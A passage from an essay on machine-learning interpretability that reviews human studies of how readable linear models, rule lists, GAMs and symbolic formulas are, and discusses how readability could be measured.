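Logistic regression is a standard example of a readable model, yet fewer than half of these people could both run a small one and say what a change would do. Some of them may not have understood the task, and a bank's analyst would surely do better. With trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model. (They also counted every memory access in the computer code, so their 100 doesn't correspond exactly to the counts in the first table.)

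The kind of complexity matters as well as the amount. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Each extra line of rules added about 1 second to the time people needed for a correct answer, each extra term in a rule's output added about 2 seconds, and each newly defined concept added about 6. The effect of repeating a condition in several rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

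Going from two lines to ten would therefore slow a reader by 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five would slow them by about 24. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. People were slower and less accurate when they had to say whether a changed input would alter the result, which is what a rejected borrower usually wants to know.

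### Visible workings and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether readable models help people make better decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a linear model. The model used either two variables (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or only its prediction. The predictions were the same across these versions in nearly every case, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

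People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-variable black box did, even though both groups would have made smaller errors by accepting their model's predictions.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw a model, and those who saw the coefficients no longer did worse. In the fourth, people who saw the coefficients did worse again unless a message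 pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

The fourth experiment used only the two-variable model, so making a model smaller isn't enough to prevent this problem. The participants were members of the public doing a single task, and doctors reading a model they use every day might do better. Still, the results count against Rudin's expectation that a judge or doctor with a readable model will notice its mistakes. Readability did help the researchers, who studied the model in advance. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because the coefficients showed them that the model would fail there, and they could have warned everyone else.

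### The limit of seven items

Designers of readable models often cite a limit of seven items. It comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items at once in working memory, the short-term store for what they are thinking about. Lage and colleagues note that an item can be a familiar group. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one, but easy for someone who recognizes the CIA, FBI and NSA.

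Miller's limit doesn't restrict readable models to seven variables, because someone using a printed rule list doesn't have to memorise it. Lage and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy between two lines and ten. The limit is more relevant to grasping a whole model, since a reader has to keep the parts in mind to think about how they combine, though how many parts fit depends on what the reader already knows. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which discusses explaining predictions on tabular data by showing typical cases, calls for experiments to find a counterpart to Miller's number for such explanations.

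Other recent work also puts familiarity ahead of size. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) argues that a model has to be simple for the mind rather than the computer, and that a linear model built from convoluted variables can be more opaque than a deep network. In a study for *Clarity* (2026), people saw only the concepts behind a concept bottleneck model's answer and judged whether the answer was right. The clearer models relied on a few relevant concepts, such as a bird's plumage pattern, while others showed crowded or inconsistent sets.

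Transparent models can still be too large for anyone to grasp whole, although people can inspect parts of them. Reading the names of Steerling-8B's roughly 135,000 concepts would take more than nine working weeks at ten seconds each. OpenAI's researchers spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted in their sparse transformers.

### Why node count is a poor guide

A formula's place on the Pareto front usually depends on how many nodes it has. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested how well this matches what people find readable. In an online survey, 334 people answered questions about randomly generated formulas, such as what a formula's output would be or whether it could ever be negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them and fitted the result,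 as a percentage, with

readability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c.

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n the number of operations, f the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and c the number of times one of these acts directly on another. For example, x₁ + x₂ + √x₃ and sin(cos(√(x₁ + x₂))) both have six nodes, but the first scores 73 and the second 57. Each direct nesting of one function inside another lowers the score as much as 22 extra nodes would.

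The equation explains only about half of the variation in people's answers, and the survey's formulas were at most four levels deep. For the 60-node formula above, the equation gives 34 if the five functions are in separate places and 16 if they form a chain, but nobody tested formulas of that size.

Even this equation doesn't account for whether a reader recognises the parts of a formula. The expressions ½mv² and ½mv^1.9 have the same number of nodes and the same score, but a physicist can read the first as a single item, kinetic energy, and has to work out what the second means.

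Constants can also lose their meaning. An object dropped from rest falls 4.905t² metres in t seconds, and a physicist will recognise 4.905 as half the acceleration due to gravity. Many programs first rescale each variable to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the times in the data average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8, the law becomes 3.14(u + 3.75)², where u is the rescaled time. This formula has only two more nodes, but the acceleration due to gravity is no longer visible in it, and a reader might mistake 3.14 for π.

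Some researchers have started to measure interpretability directly. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) scores solutions to bin-packing problems by how far they depart from an intuitive packing method, how hard each bin's contents are to take in at a glance, and how disordered the display looks.

### Curves that mislead

A GAM's curves are easy to look at, but they can give a false impression when the variables are related. As a made-up example, suppose a house uses 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, plus 1 for every hour that its heat pump runs. The pump heats in winter and cools in summer, and it runs for about t²/20 hours a day, where t is the outdoor temperature minus 18 degrees. Two additive models fit equally well:

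use = 2 + h and use = 2 + 2h − t²/20,

where h is the hours the pump runs. On a day with t = 10 and h = 5, both give 7. In the second model, the curve for temperature is a hill, which suggests that extreme weather saves electricity. If the pump breaks down on such a day, the first model predicts 2 kilowatt-hours and the second predicts −3.

An ordinary correlation check wouldn't reveal the problem. If hot and cold days are equally common and equally extreme, the correlation between t and h is zero, because h rises toward both extremes. Statisticians call this kind of redundancy concurvity, meaning that some curve for one variable nearly equals a sum of curves for the others. It can arise in many more ways in a GAM with 40 variables than in one with five.

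*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) gives an example with seven variables, three of which affect the outcome directly. A GAM with those three had a typical error of 0.528. When another variable replaced one of the three, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. An analyst with only the second model would see a clear curve for a variable with no direct effect.

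Pair terms add another ambiguity, because a surface can absorb part of a single variable's curve. Builders can prevent this by requiring each surface to average zero along each of its variables, but no such rule determines which of two related variables accounts for an effect. In Lipton's example, the apparent link between vaccination and flu risk is positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Zhang and colleagues think one stable set of curves may be enough for automating a decision, but they suggest showing experts several good models when the aim is to learn about the data.

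### Can modules make a large model readable?

Physicists have long worked with equations too complicated to grasp at a glance, so a transparent model's size alone may seem a weak objection to it. In relativity, for example, a particle's energy is mc²/√(1 − v²/c²). The same square root appears in the formulas for momentum, time and length, so physicists write γ for 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and the energy becomes γmc². They also look at limiting cases. At speeds far below the speed of light, γ is about 1 + v²/(2c²), so the energy is about mc² + ½mv², a constant plus the familiar energy of motion. They can use software to plot the energy at the speeds in between.

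A reader could divide a 60-node formula into ten named parts of six nodes each. But in an experiment by Lage and colleagues, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts than with rules that spelled out the same concepts, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The names were new to people and appeared only twice, whereas a physicist has seen γ hundreds of times. A name therefore helps most when the part recurs elsewhere or already means something. A group such as |x − 0.02|^0.38, from the formula for galaxies, neither recurs elsewhere nor has an established meaning.

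The parts also have to be fairly independent. Suppose a formula is A − B, where A is about 1,000 and B is about 998. A reader whose simplified version of A is accurate to within 1% could still be off by 10 when the result is only 2.

A formula's limiting cases can leave out the behaviour that matters most. In modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), the "Simple" and "Standard" formulas agree at very high and very low accelerations but differ in between, and because of that difference, galaxy data strongly favour the "Simple" formula.

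Software can help people examine models of any size, including black boxes, but people can often also prove things about a transparent model. For example, a program can prove that predicted risk never falls with age in a GAM without pair terms just by comparing neighbouring steps of the age curve. Proving the same for a large network is usually much harder. A GAM with 40 curves may therefore be easy to audit even when it is too large to grasp.

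### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe detector designs that experts could calculate but not understand. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. Their AI system found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. Physicists can compute what each design does, by hand or with software, but after half a year of analysis the team still couldn't say why the designs worked.

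Krenn expects this to become more common. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, in which Krenn warns of computer solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

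Some evidence supports that hope. Krenn's team used to need weeks to understand a computer-designed quantum experiment. In 2021 it introduced Theseus, a program that represents such experiments as graphs and removes every connection the experiment doesn't need. The physicists then saw at once why one design worked and extended the idea to more complicated quantum states. A better representation helped them more than extra calculation, but the detector designs show that a useful one can be hard to find.

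Krenn and Champion also propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain solutions, answer questions and set exercises. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried something similar in chess. Grandmasters solved puzzles based on ideas from the program AlphaZero and got better at such puzzles. Their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how fully. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and a scientist must also be able to explain a method to colleagues.

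### A measure of readability

People's sense of understanding is an unreliable measure. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 people in France to imagine that an algorithm with six inputs had refused them a loan. A quarter saw a points system, a quarter saw Shapley values, a quarter saw which changes would have reversed the decision, and the rest got no explanation.

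| What people saw | Felt able to get the loan next time (1–7) | Right answers on how to do it (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.97 | 0.49 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 |
| Changes that would reverse the decision | 4.86 | 1.05 |

Shapley values made people feel more capable but hardly improved their answers. People did score best with Shapley values on a different task, judging whether a given input had counted for or against the applicant. A single readability score would not show this difference between tasks.

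A useful measure would therefore test each ability separately, with the people who will use the model. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses short questions about what a fitted model does, which could serve as a template. The pass rate was 94% for naming the variable that contributed most to a prediction, but 27% for working out the effect of changing two variables at once. Based on the apartment experiments, researchers could add cases in which the model is badly wrong, to see whether people notice. To test whether people understand the model as a whole, researchers could use a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation.

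Researchers could test whether a 40-curve GAM is still readable by randomly assigning doctors versions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 curves. Another group would get a black box with explanations, and everyone would have the same amount of time. If doctors with 40 curves caught no more planted errors than the black-box group, the larger GAM would have no advantage for catching errors, though it might still be easier to audit. A test for scientists would need to be longer, such as having them apply a model's idea to a new problem. Krenn and Champion turned de Regt and Dieks's criterion into a test based on teaching, but they admit it can't be run on a large scale.

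Researchers can build such measurements into the search for models. Virgolin and colleagues replaced node count with their readability equation in a formula search and ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 datasets. At the same position on the trade-off between accuracy and readability, the new version's formulas were as accurate as the old version's or significantly more so. But a search will gain accuracy in whatever ways its measure doesn't penalize, even if they make formulas harder to understand. The readability equation, for example, gives ½mv² and ½mv^1.9 the same score.
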